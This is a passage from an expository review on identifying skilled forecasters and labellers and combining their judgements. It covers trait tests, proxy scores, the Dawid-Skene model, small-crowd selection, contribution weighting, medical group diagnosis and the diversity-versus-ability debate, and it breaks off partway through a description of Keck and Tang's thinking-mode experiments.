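A new panel has no track record, so its organiser must start with tests and questionnaires. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) measured how soon a track record becomes informative. They used data from two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Before the first season, volunteers answered 106 items from four reasoning tests, two questionnaires on cognitive style and a quiz on world politics. The analysis covered the 326 volunteers who then made at least five forecasts each, on a total of 188 questions.

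These traits, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Education accounted for nearly half of that, intelligence for about a fifth and cognitive style for slightly less. In the second season, 547 paid workers from Mechanical Turk took a shorter set of tests and forecast on 398 questions. Their traits explained 11% of the differences in accuracy, and education contributed nothing, perhaps because only about one worker in nine had a bachelor's degree.

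To compare traits with track records, the researchers sorted the first season's questions by resolution date. They then predicted accuracy on the last 108 questions, using what an organiser would have known after the first 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80. Once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than traits did. After 80, performance, traits and demographics together explained 57% of the differences in accuracy.

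However, "performance" in this analysis included how many forecasts people had made as well as how accurate they had been. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts, which reflected how often people returned to revise them, was a more useful signal than accuracy. In the second season, workers had to make at least five forecasts a session to be paid, so they differed less in activity, and measured accuracy was the best performance signal from the start.

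Himmelstein and colleagues also tested whether giving skilled forecasters more weight improved the combined forecast. They ranked 202 first-season forecasters by predicted skill and gave the higher-ranked ones more weight on 64 new questions. On the doubled Brier scale, the unweighted crowd scored 0.271 and the weighted crowds scored between 0.236 and 0.251, an improvement of 7–13%. The crowd weighted only by traits scored 0.239, about as well as crowds weighted by past accuracy. In the second season, weighting improved the score by only 2–5%, from 0.339 to between 0.323 and 0.331, and traits alone helped least. Most of the benefit came from having some reasonable estimate of skill, and more elaborate statistical estimates added little.

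### A one-hour test

Even twenty forecasting questions can take months to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute has therefore developed an hour-long test that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*).

One task in the project tests for denominator neglect, the mistake of thinking that 9 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. In another, people revise a probability as new evidence arrives, and other tasks use number patterns or vocabulary. The institute has released tasks from the project as free software called *fpt-battery*.

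The forecasting questions concern numerical series, such as the change in American food prices over twelve months. People give several estimates for each question to show how low or high the figure might be. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues divide each error by the series' past standard deviation, so that errors in dollars can be compared with errors in percentages. An error of one dollar therefore counts for more when the price has varied little.

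According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. In a preregistered analysis, Setti and colleagues used forecasts from survey waves 2, 4 and 6 to predict accuracy in waves 1 and 7. The predictions were therefore for questions that had not been used to measure each person's skill. If the 75% is an ordinary squared correlation, predicted and actual accuracy correlated at about 0.87.

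Much of that predictive power comes from the forecasting questions, which take a month or more to resolve, so an hour of testing gives only a provisional result on the day. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an article in the newsletter *Telling the Future* about an earlier version of the test, reports that the whole test explained over 60% of the variance and the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%.

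*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examined how much testing time is worthwhile. In a pilot with 170 people, the full set of reasoning tasks took 103 minutes and correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.70, while a 17-minute selection correlated at 0.61. In the main study, 1,194 people took the full set and forecast on 36 questions. The correlation was 0.67, so the tasks accounted for 45% of the variance in accuracy.

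These correlations are far higher than the 0.15 to 0.30 for single tests in tournaments. Averaging many tests removes some of the luck in each, and the project recruited people online, who may have varied more in ability than tournament volunteers do. Everyone also forecast on a fixed set of questions, whereas tournament forecasters often choose which questions to answer. All the questions were numerical, which may favour people who are good with numbers, so the test might be worse at predicting skill in other kinds of judgement.

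Some abilities predicted accuracy even among people with similar scores on conventional intelligence tests. One was sensitivity to base rates, meaning how often something happens in general. A person with this ability who is asked whether a restaurant will survive its first five years starts from the proportion of restaurants that do. Another was Bayesian reasoning, or changing a probability by the right amount when evidence arrives. If a restaurant has a 50% chance of surviving, and survivors are twice as likely as failures to be full in their first month, a full first month should raise the chance to 67%.

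The test identifies weak forecasters better than outstanding ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the reasoning tasks gave more information about people of below-average ability. The top fifth of test-takers forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters, but a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so an organiser who admitted only the top quarter would have excluded them.

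### Scoring people before the answers are known

Some forecasts take decades to resolve, and many datasets have labels that nobody ever checks, but an organiser can still compare evaluators with one another. One way is with a proxy score, which is a Brier score that uses the crowd's consensus in place of the outcome. If the consensus is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% scores (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and one who says 20% scores (0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.25.

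Proxy scores work because a crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's tend to be accurate too. Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated proxy scores on half of each Good Judgment forecaster's questions and compared them with actual accuracy on the other half. The correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.74 for past accuracy, which can't be calculated until the answers are known. Proxy scores based on first forecasts alone had a correlation of 0.52, and an organiser can calculate those within days of posting a question.

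Closeness to the consensus was the strongest sign of skill in a statistical model that selected among the signs available before any question resolves. The next strongest were boldness (how far a person's first forecasts were from an even split) and updating habits. Reasoning tests added very little once the model included these three signs, and political knowledge, education and self-rated expertise added nothing.

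Similarity scores apply the same idea to yes-or-no answers. A person's score is the share of questions on which they agree with another evaluator, averaged over all the other evaluators. Kurvers and colleagues (2019), whose results the review includes, found that people's ranks on similarity and on accuracy correlated at 0.56 to 0.84. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy on the same questions, so these figures probably overstate how well similarity would predict accuracy on new ones.

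The arithmetic shows when similarity is a good guide. Suppose one person is right with probability a, each of the others is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two people agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) = (1 − p) + a × (2p − 1)

If the others are right 70% of the time, a person with accuracy a will agree with them on a fraction 0.3 + 0.4a of questions. Somebody who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 66% of questions, and somebody who is right 60% of the time on 54%. But if the others are right only 40% of the time, the fraction is 0.6 − 0.2a, so the most accurate person has the lowest similarity score.

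### The Dawid-Skene model

Similarity scores count agreement with a poor labeller as much as agreement with a good one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that avoids this by estimating the labellers' accuracy and the correct labels together. Each is easy to estimate if the other is known, so the method starts with a guess at the labels and uses it to calculate each labeller's accuracy. It then uses those accuracies to work out the most probable labels, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

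Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each examine ten X-rays and record whether they see a fracture. All three agree on four X-rays. On the other six, Ann is outvoted once, Ben twice and Cal three times. In a simplified version of the model, each labeller has a single accuracy across all X-rays, and an X-ray is as likely to show a fracture as not.

**Step 1: guess the labels.** The majority vote provides the first guess.

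The second step is to estimate each evaluator's accuracy from how often they agree with the majority. Ann agrees on nine of the ten scans, Ben on eight and Cal on seven, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

**Step 3: re-estimate the labels.** On the scan where Ann was outvoted, either Ben and Cal are right and Ann is wrong, or the reverse. Assuming independent errors, the two possibilities have these probabilities:

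Ben and Cal right: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.056

Ann right: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054

The chance that Ann is right is therefore 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.056), or 49%. The majority is now only slightly more likely to be right on this scan, though it had looked clearly ahead before. The same calculation gives the majority a 99% chance of being right on scans where all three agree, 84% where Ben was outvoted and 94% where Cal was.

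**Step 4 is to repeat the calculation.** Each labeller now gets partial credit for each scan, equal to the probability that their answer is right. Ann gets 0.49 of a point for the disputed scan, and Ben and Cal get 0.51 each. Adding up the credit gives new accuracies, which give new probabilities for the labels, and so on.

| Round | Ann's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right on the disputed scan |
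|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 70% | 49% |
| 2 | 89% | 76% | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 61% | 65% |
| Eventually | 100% | 70% | 60% | 100% |

By the second round, the method gives Ann's answer more weight than the majority's. Ben and Cal agree with each other on only five of the ten scans, as often as they would by chance, but Ben agrees with Ann on seven and Cal agrees with her on six. The simplest explanation is that Ann knows the answers and the other two make unrelated mistakes.

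The final figure of 100% for Ann is more than ten scans can support, and a real project would need many more. The full Dawid-Skene model also estimates how common fractures are and gives each labeller one error rate for scans with a fracture and another for scans without. It can therefore detect a labeller who reports a fracture on almost every scan.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

Dawid-Skene assumes that labellers err independently given the true answer, and proxy and similarity scores also rely on other people not making the same errors. Suppose Ben and Cal trained at the same hospital and both overlook the same type of hairline fracture, which appears in four of the ten scans. Ann identifies all ten scans correctly, while Ben and Cal both get those four wrong and the other six right.

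The majority is now wrong on four scans. In step 2, Ben and Cal appear to be 100% accurate and Ann 60%, when the truth is the other way round. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because the method now assigns zero probability to an error by Ben or Cal. More labellers from the same hospital would only strengthen the false result.

Proxy scores fail in the same way. If the consensus gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 90% has a perfect proxy score of 0 but a poor Brier score of 0.81. A forecaster who said 20% has a poor proxy score of 0.49 but a good Brier score of 0.04. Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that proxy scores may be of limited use for finding accurate forecasters with unusual views, who are also the most likely to correct a shared error. To find them, an organiser needs at least some questions with known answers. In the X-ray example, a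 few hairline fractures confirmed by a more detailed scan would be enough to show that Ann was right.

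## Should a panel keep only its most skilled members?

An organiser who keeps only the person with the best record may be choosing someone who was lucky. The *Wall Street Journal* asks about fifty economists for forecasts every six months, and Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate in the second half of 2005. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that over the following six months, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Even if all fifty economists had similar ability, one of them would still come top each time.

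The organiser could instead average everyone's estimates, or only those of a small group of the best members. Mannes and colleagues compared these policies on two collections of past estimates. One held 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, made by nearly 1,400 people in laboratory studies. The other held about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made six months ahead for the Philadelphia survey. For each question, the researchers ranked people by their accuracy on either the previous question alone or all earlier questions. They then measured how much lower each policy's error was than the average member's.

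| Policy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best person on the previous question | 12% | 15% |
| Best person over the whole record | 25% | 10% |
| Mean of everybody | 37% | 21% |
| Mean of a small group, chosen on the previous question | 34% | 26% |
| Mean of a small group, chosen on the whole record | 42% | 24% |

*Reduction in error compared with the average member. The small-group figures are averages over groups of two to ten people.*

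Trusting the best individual was the worst policy in both collections. Small groups clearly beat the best individual but only modestly beat the whole panel. Their advantage over the whole panel was statistically clear in only one of the four comparisons, where the researchers chose economists based on their previous forecast.

### How many members to keep

The right number of members depended on how much the organiser knew about their past performance. In the laboratory data, when people were chosen on the previous question alone, it took five to match the mean of everybody, and no small group beat it. When they were chosen on their whole record, two matched it and seven beat it. Among the economists, three were enough if chosen on the previous forecast and six if chosen on the whole record. *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, published by Mannes and colleagues in 2014, extended this work to 90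 datasets and reported that five knowledgeable judges did very well in a wide range of settings.

The formula for shared error explains why a few people can be enough. Suppose fifty judges each have an error variance of 100 and their errors correlate at 0.6. The mean of all fifty has an error variance of 60.8, and the mean of five drawn at random has 68. Five judges whose individual error variances are 11% below average, and whose errors are as correlated as the rest, would therefore match the full panel. If errors were uncorrelated, the fifty would have a variance of 2 and the five would have 20, so the chosen five would need individual variances 90% below average. Selection therefore needs a smaller skill advantage to help when judges share most of their error, because the forty-five dismissed members were contributing little.

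People who can choose which panel members to keep tend to keep too few. In one of Mannes and colleagues' experiments, students predicted an American interest rate over 24 periods by picking from eleven real economists, whose past errors they could see. Students who had to choose between one economist and the mean of all eleven picked a single economist 80% of the time. Those who could average any subset most often picked two. Even the ideal group size would have gained them very little on this panel. Always averaging the previous period's top two would have missed by 0.51 percentage points on average, compared with 0.48 for all eleven, 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six. Only 16 of the 80 students did better than they would have by averaging all eleven every time.

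A reluctance to average may be part of the reason. The researchers asked 96 adults about a committee whose five members made forecasts of film attendance that were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 respectively. Of the adults, 67 expected the mean of the five forecasts to be off by 30, which would be right only if all five members always erred in the same direction.

### Selecting from a very large crowd

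Professional economists have already passed through several rounds of selection. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) studied a much larger crowd whose skill varied more, the players of an online fantasy football game. About 2.5 million people played in the 2012/13 season. Each player, called a manager, picks fifteen footballers from the English Premier League and every week names one of them captain, whose points count double.

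The researchers predicted the skill of 61,635 managers who had played before, using how many seasons they had played and how highly they had ranked. They treated each choice of captain as a vote. A crowd's score was the total number of points its most popular captain each week earned over the 38-week season.

Copying one manager at random would have earned 212 points on average. The whole crowd's choices earned about 280, roughly the same as the combined choices of thirty or more managers picked at random. Every crowd of the best-ranked managers, from a handful up to 10,000, scored over 300. Even good managers did worse alone. Copying a random member of the predicted top 100 earned 277, and 93% of the 10,000 managers failed to reach 300 with their own captains. Giving better managers' votes more weight improved the crowds' scores only slightly.

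These results come from one season, and the crowds overlap because the top 1,000 includes the top 100, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same number of separate successes would be. Managers could only choose a captain from their own squad, so the votes reflected budgets and earlier purchases as well as judgement. The ranking is more reliable, because the researchers fitted their model to data from earlier seasons and other managers.

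Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when adding a voter improves a majority vote between two options. If errors are independent and the group is large, the newcomer's edge over a coin toss must be at least half the group's average edge. For example, if members are right 70% of the time, their edge is 20 percentage points, so the newcomer needs an edge of at least 10 points and must be right at least 60% of the time.

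In one example, the best person is right 80% of the time, and each further person's edge over a coin toss is 2% smaller than the previous person's, so everyone is better than a coin toss. The majority is most accurate with 61 voters, when it is right more than 99% of the time. With 1,000 voters it is right 83% of the time, and with 10,000 only 62%, because thousands of near-random votes outweigh the informed ones. Correlated errors would lower the peak accuracy, but admitting everyone could still make the majority less accurate.

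### Scoring people by what they add

All these methods rank people by their own accuracy. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, proposed ranking them by how much they improve the panel. Their score runs from 0 to 100, and for a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 − Brier score), so constant answers of 50% earn 75. The method has four steps:

1. Score the panel's mean forecast on each event whose outcome is known.
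2. Remove one judge and score the mean of the others on the events that this judge had answered.
3. Subtract the score without the judge from the score with the judge, and average the differences. This is the judge's contribution.
4. Drop everybody whose contribution is negative, and weight the others' future forecasts in proportion to their contributions.

Suppose four judges always give identical forecasts. On four events out of five, they assign 90% to the outcome that occurs, but on the fifth, a surprise, they assign it only 10%. A fifth judge, Uma, assigns 50% to the outcome that occurs on each of the four ordinary events and 80% on the surprise.

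| | Own score | Panel's score without this judge | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four similar judges | 83.0 | 86.3 | −0.4 |
| Uma | 79.2 | 83.0 | +2.9 |

*The full panel of five scores 85.9.*

Uma is the least accurate of the five, yet she is the only one with a positive contribution. She makes the panel slightly less accurate on the ordinary events, where the others were already nearly right. On the surprise, she raises the panel's forecast from 10% to 24%, and a correction reduces squared error most when the panel is far from the truth. Removing one of the other four does not make the panel less accurate, because the remaining three give the same forecast.

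The example also shows a weakness in step 4. All four similar judges have negative contributions, so an organiser following the rule would drop them together and leave Uma alone, with a score of 79.2 instead of the panel's 85.9. The rule fails here because each contribution measures the effect of removing one person while everybody else stays, not the effect of removing several people at once. This limitation matters most in a small panel with near-duplicates.

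The method did well in a large crowd. Budescu and Chen tested it on a public website where volunteers forecast current events, using the 420 people who had answered at least ten of 104 questions. The plain mean scored 83.7. Averaging only the 220 or so people with positive contributions raised the score to 86.5, and also weighting them by contribution raised it to 88.3. Most of the gain came from choosing whom to include. When the researchers applied the method to 90 later events, updating the weights as each one resolved, it beat the plain mean on 71.

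Weighting the same 420 people by their past accuracy gave a score of only 77.4, worse than not weighting them at all. This is weaker evidence against accuracy weights than it seems, because the volunteers chose which events to forecast and the researchers do not describe correcting for difficulty. Anyone who stuck to easy events would have looked more skilled than they were. Measuring contribution removes much of this advantage because it compares people with the crowd on the same events. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, weights based on past accuracy had improved the crowd's forecasts.

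Budescu and Chen then analysed the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2011. Forecasters spread their probabilities over seven ranges of inflation, and someone who gave every range the same probability would score 57.1. The plain mean scored 57.9, the contribution-weighted mean 61.0, and the unweighted mean of the top six contributors 62.6. Keeping fewer than three people gave a lower score than the plain mean. The researchers found that six was best by trying every size on these data, so the best number might be different in another survey.

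Among the 76 forecasters with at least ten predictions, fifteen resembled Uma. Their own scores averaged 51.0, below the uninformed level, but their average contribution was positive. They did well in some periods and badly in others, perhaps because they relied on clues that mattered only at certain times. For the growth forecasts, both the plain mean and the weighted mean scored below the uninformed level, and selecting members cannot add knowledge that the panel lacks.

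*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* used American and euro-zone surveys of forecasters to compare three ways of choosing a small group: by individual accuracy, by contribution to the group, and by a new sequential search. The sequential search picked better groups more consistently. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* offers a statistical test of whether a track record is long enough to justify using a weighted average instead of a simple one.

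### When the best doctor should overrule the vote

Medical panels often choose between two actions, such as recalling a patient for more tests or not. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms and found that the group could outperform even the best radiologist. They tested majority votes and quorum rules, under which a patient is recalled if at least a set number of radiologists think it necessary.

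In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues followed this up by asking what conditions doctors must meet for a group to be more accurate than its best member. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses*, they used existing data on breast and skin cancer, with more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors. They calculated each doctor's accuracy, put the doctors into hypothetical groups and compared each group's answer with that of its best member. They chose the group's answer in two ways, using either the majority's diagnosis or that of the most confident doctor.

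Groups of doctors made more accurate diagnoses than their best member only when the members were similarly accurate. When their accuracy differed too much, combining their diagnoses gave worse results than following the best doctor. This held for groups of different sizes and for best doctors of different ability.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the panel's most skilled member. Suppose three doctors vote, one of whom is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two weaker doctors outvote the best one when the best is right in 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of cases, but correct the best one's mistakes in only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. The majority is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best doctor alone.

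For the vote to help, the corrections must outnumber the mistaken reversals. If the best doctor has accuracy a and each of the others has accuracy q, this means

(q / (1 − q))² > a / (1 − a)

A doctor who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. For a majority vote with two equally accurate colleagues to beat the doctor alone, each colleague needs odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75%. If both colleagues are right 80% of the time, the majority is right 93% of the time, but if both are right 70% of the time, it is right only 87% of the time.

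Weighting votes by skill keeps weaker members from lowering a panel's accuracy, but the panel may still do no better than its best member. If doctors judge independently, the odds that they are right multiply when they agree. A doctor who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, so five who agree have odds of 7.6 to 1. That is less than the 9 to 1 of the best doctor, who is right 90% of the time. Six would have to agree to justify overruling the best doctor, so in a group of three the ideal weighting follows the best doctor alone. Weaker judges can contribute more easily to numerical estimates, because a small weight on their estimates can move the average slightly without reversing the answer.

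A hospital can follow its best doctor only if it knows who that is. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine, and concluded that combining decisions is the better policy when nobody knows how accurate the individual readers are. The group is still more accurate than its average member, and average accuracy is all a hospital could expect if it picked a reader at random.

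Groups of non-specialists diagnosed cases more accurately than individual specialists did, even within the specialists' own field, in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019). The study used online cases for which doctors and medical students had each listed possible diagnoses. Combining the lists of as few as two people improved on individual accuracy, and accuracy rose with groups of up to nine.

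### What selection and averaging each improve

Selecting skilled members and averaging members' judgements reduce different parts of the error. In the Bias-Information-Noise model, which Satopää and colleagues used to analyse the Good Judgment forecasts, a forecaster picks up some signals that bear on the event, which are the forecaster's information, and some that don't, which produce noise.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who forecasts 30% every day has no bias and no noise, but also no information about any particular day. Someone who checks the radar and forecasts 5% on some days and 90% on others has a lot of information, if it rains on 5% of the first group of days and 90% of the second. Someone who uses tea leaves might give equally extreme forecasts that are pure noise.

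In the Good Judgment data, averaging improved the Brier score by about 0.05 for forecasts that untrained people made thirty days before an event resolved. Lower noise improved the score by about 0.07, but added bias and lost information worsened it by about 0.02. The bias arises because probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. Noise can push a forecast of 95% far down but at most 5 points up, so the mean drifts towards 50%.

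Averaging forecasts loses information when the forecasters know different things. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each has a separate clue that raises the chance to 70%. Their mean is 70%, but someone who had both clues would multiply the odds, (7/3) × (7/3) = 5.4 to 1, and say 84%. Satopää and colleagues tested a statistical method that corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from its starting point. About half of the method's improvement came from lower noise, and the rest came from lower bias and better use of information.

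A good track record can reflect steadier judgement, more knowledge or less bias, and the researchers expected that giving accurate forecasters more weight would help with all three. In a large panel, though, choosing steady people matters less because averaging already removes most of the random error particular to each member. The organiser of such a panel needs people who know more or are less biased, since more averaging would not provide either quality.

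The tournament results are consistent with this division of labour. Averaging forecasts from 75 untrained people instead of 5 brought only a fairly small further gain. Discarding extreme forecasts before averaging improved the result for untrained people but made almost no difference for superforecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite recent work suggesting that members' skill may matter more to a crowd's accuracy than the method of eliciting or combining their forecasts.

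### Does diversity trump ability?

People who oppose selecting by ability often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, usually under the slogan "diversity trumps ability". It concerns teams that search for the best solution to a problem. Everyone agrees on the value of each possible solution, and a single solution is best. Team members take turns, each either improving the current solution or leaving it alone, until nobody can improve it.

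Hong and Page assumed that no solver can reach the best solution from every starting point, and that for every other solution the pool contains someone who can improve it. They also assumed that one type of solver is better on average than any other. They proved that, if the pool is large enough, a sufficiently large team drawn at random will outperform an equally large team of the best individuals.

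In a simple example, four solutions are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ida can turn a 1 or a 2 into a 4 but gets stuck at 3. Joe can turn a 3 into a 4 but gets stuck at 1 and 2. Averaged over the four starting points, Ida ends with 3.75 points and Joe with 2.75. In a big enough pool, the ten best solvers are all of Ida's type, so they still get stuck at 3 when they work together. If half the pool is like Joe, a random ten will almost certainly include both types, and a group with both types always reaches 4.

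The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. Thompson objected that its conclusion follows almost immediately from its assumptions, which make the "best" team a set of copies of one person and guarantee that a large random team includes someone who can make progress wherever the others get stuck. Hong and Page had also run a computer simulation without such copies, in which random teams did better than teams of the best. Thompson attributed that result to randomness, which is well known to help in search, rather than to diversity.

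In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Singer replied that the teams succeeded because their members used different methods, and that randomness was only the way of forming the teams. The same year, Patrick Grim and colleagues reran the simulation on less random problems, where nearby solutions have similar values, and found that teams of the best individuals could then win. On a very random problem, success on one part is a poor predictor of success on another, so "ability" in the simulation hardly amounts to expertise. These replies do not refute Thompson's point about the theorem's assumptions, but the simulations do show that variety of method can help a search under some conditions.

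None of this applies directly to a panel that averages estimates. When Joe turns a 3 into a 4, the whole team can see that the new solution is better and keeps it, and if he cannot improve a solution, it stays as it was. A panel estimating next year's inflation cannot tell which estimate is best, so a bad estimate from Joe counts as much in the mean as a good one from Ida. Whether Joe belongs on that panel depends on how large his errors are and how strongly they correlate with Ida's.

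## Do people with different thinking styles make different errors?

In Hong and Page's theorem, Ida and Joe get stuck at different points because they search in different ways. People who make estimates or forecasts also differ in thinking style. A panel's organiser would want more people with a particular style if it goes with higher accuracy, but a mix of styles if people with different styles are about equally accurate and make different errors. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy rather than differences in errors.

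### Four questionnaires about style

Researchers who run forecasting tournaments have mainly used four measures of cognitive style. One is actively open-minded thinking, the habit of weighing evidence fairly even when it contradicts one's own beliefs. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project rated their agreement with seven statements about it on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated another eleven statements to measure need for closure, which is the wish to reach a conclusion quickly and a dislike of ambiguity. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition also measured need for cognition, or willingness to put effort into reasoning.

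The fourth measure draws on an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog "knows one big thing" and tries to explain as much as possible with it, while a fox "knows many small things" and improvises an explanation for each case. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, forecasters rated which animal they resembled when making predictions, on a five-point scale from "very much more fox-like" to "very much more hedgehog-like".

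| Description of the person | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Actively open-minded | 0.15, 0.10 and 0.00 in three samples |
| High need for cognition | 0.15 |
| High need for closure | −0.03 |
| More fox than hedgehog | 0.09 |

*Results from the two tournaments. A positive figure means that people who fit the description were more accurate.*

Open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy among 743 Good Judgment forecasters, which means the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters would be the more accurate one only about 53% of the time. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review of the Good Judgment research, states without qualification that more open-minded forecasters were more accurate, which is true only on average. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, Atanasov and Himmelstein report, the correlation was 0.15 among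 the first season's volunteers and zero among the second season's paid workers. Reasoning tests predict accuracy better than open-mindedness does, and track records predict it better than either.

Measurement error may partly explain this weak correlation. People's answers to the seven open-mindedness statements were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability roughly estimates what a perfectly reliable questionnaire would have found, but this raises the correlation only from 0.10 to 0.12.

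The volunteers were also unusually alike. All of them had a university degree, their average open-mindedness score was 5.9 out of 7, and the lowest was 4, the middle of the scale. A tournament that included some very closed-minded forecasters might have found a stronger relationship. In laboratory studies, though, people who scored high for open-mindedness searched for information longer and estimated uncertain quantities more accurately. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* cites earlier work in which people with an analytic style were less easily swayed by how a choice was framed.

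Open-minded people also tend to do somewhat better on reasoning tests, so ability may explain part of their accuracy. In the Good Judgment data, open-mindedness no longer clearly predicted accuracy once the researchers allowed for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, though it still had a small effect of its own in a fuller statistical model.

How people describe themselves can even mislead. Forecasters who rated themselves as more conscientious were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of −0.13, although conscientiousness goes with good performance in most jobs.

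### Foxes, hedgehogs and confidence

Foxes' reputation as good forecasters comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the probabilities of political events up to five years ahead, such as a peaceful end to apartheid, and found that the foxes among them were better calibrated. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation as 0.35 in one place and 0.30 in another. Both figures are far above the 0.09 from the Good Judgment Project and the 0.08 that Atanasov and Himmelstein found when they reanalysed its data with a ten-item questionnaire.

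The correlation of 0.09 is almost the same size as the 0.10 for open-mindedness, and with 743 people both would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Good Judgment researchers nevertheless saw a clear relationship only in the second. Foxes probably did have a slight advantage in the later tournament, but it was much smaller than the one in Tetlock's book.

One reason for the gap is that the studies scored different things. Calibration is one part of accuracy, and a forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That takes discrimination, the other part of accuracy, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Most Good Judgment forecasters were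 fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out mainly for their discrimination, so a fox's caution may have had less room to improve calibration.

The tasks differed as well. Good Judgment questions stayed open for about three and a half months on average, and forecasters regularly saw their scores, so an overconfident hedgehog could learn from them. The ten-item questionnaire also had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for that would raise the correlation from 0.08 to about 0.14, still less than half of Tetlock's figure.

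In another large study, *Personality, Cognitive Style, Motivation, and Aptitude Predict Systematic Trends in Analytic Forecasting* (2014), 927 people from across the United States answered 129 geopolitical questions over a year. They also completed a long series of questionnaires, and the researchers reduced their answers to four dimensions of personality, style and motivation. These dimensions predicted accuracy no better than aptitude tests such as the SAT, the American university entrance exam. They affected accuracy mainly through biases in how confident people were.

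A panel could benefit from including people with opposite biases. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If an overconfident forecaster says 90% and an overcautious one says 50%, their average is right. But researchers can't tell from a correlation between style and individual accuracy whether people with different styles err in opposite directions, or on different questions. They have to compare the errors directly.

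### Telling people how to think

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, compared errors between thinking modes rather than thinking styles. They randomly assigned people to judge by intuition or by analysis, so any difference in errors came from the instructions or from chance.

Keck and Tang started from dual-process theory, which holds that people form judgements either by fast, automatic intuition or by slow, deliberate analysis. Suppose two people estimate a stranger's weight from a photograph. One goes by intuition and thinks of the weight of a similar-looking cousin. The other works out the stranger's height and then adjusts for build. Keck and Tang reasoned that because these two people use different information, their mistakes should have less in common than those of two people who both think of a cousin.

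In the first experiment, 152 people at a European university estimated the dates of 40 historical events. The intuitive group had seven seconds per question and was told to rely entirely on intuition and avoid consciously thinking about the answer. The analytical group had unlimited time and was told to think carefully about their reasons and ignore any gut instinct. A control group had unlimited time and no instructions about how to think. Everyone could earn up to €6 extra for accuracy.

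Keck and Tang then used a computer to form crowds from these answers. They drew people at random, either all from one group or half from the intuitive group and half from the analytical group, and took the mean of their estimates for each event. They repeated this 10,000 times for each type and size of crowd. The repetition reduces the effect of chance in who was drawn, but the evidence is still only 152 people's answers to 40 questions.

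In the second experiment, 98 people gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss in each of the 48 group-stage matches before the 2018 World Cup. They received the same instructions as in the first experiment, with ten seconds per match for the intuitive group. Nobody knows the true probability of a football result, so the researchers measured how far the forecasts were from the probabilities implied by bookmakers' odds.

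The third experiment, which Keck and Tang preregistered, was much larger. On Mechanical Turk, 3,695 people each estimated the weight of a person in one photograph, and could earn a bonus by coming within ten pounds. Each group gave about 31 estimates for each of the 40 photographs. Because each participant made only one judgement, no individual's habits could affect the results for more than one photograph.

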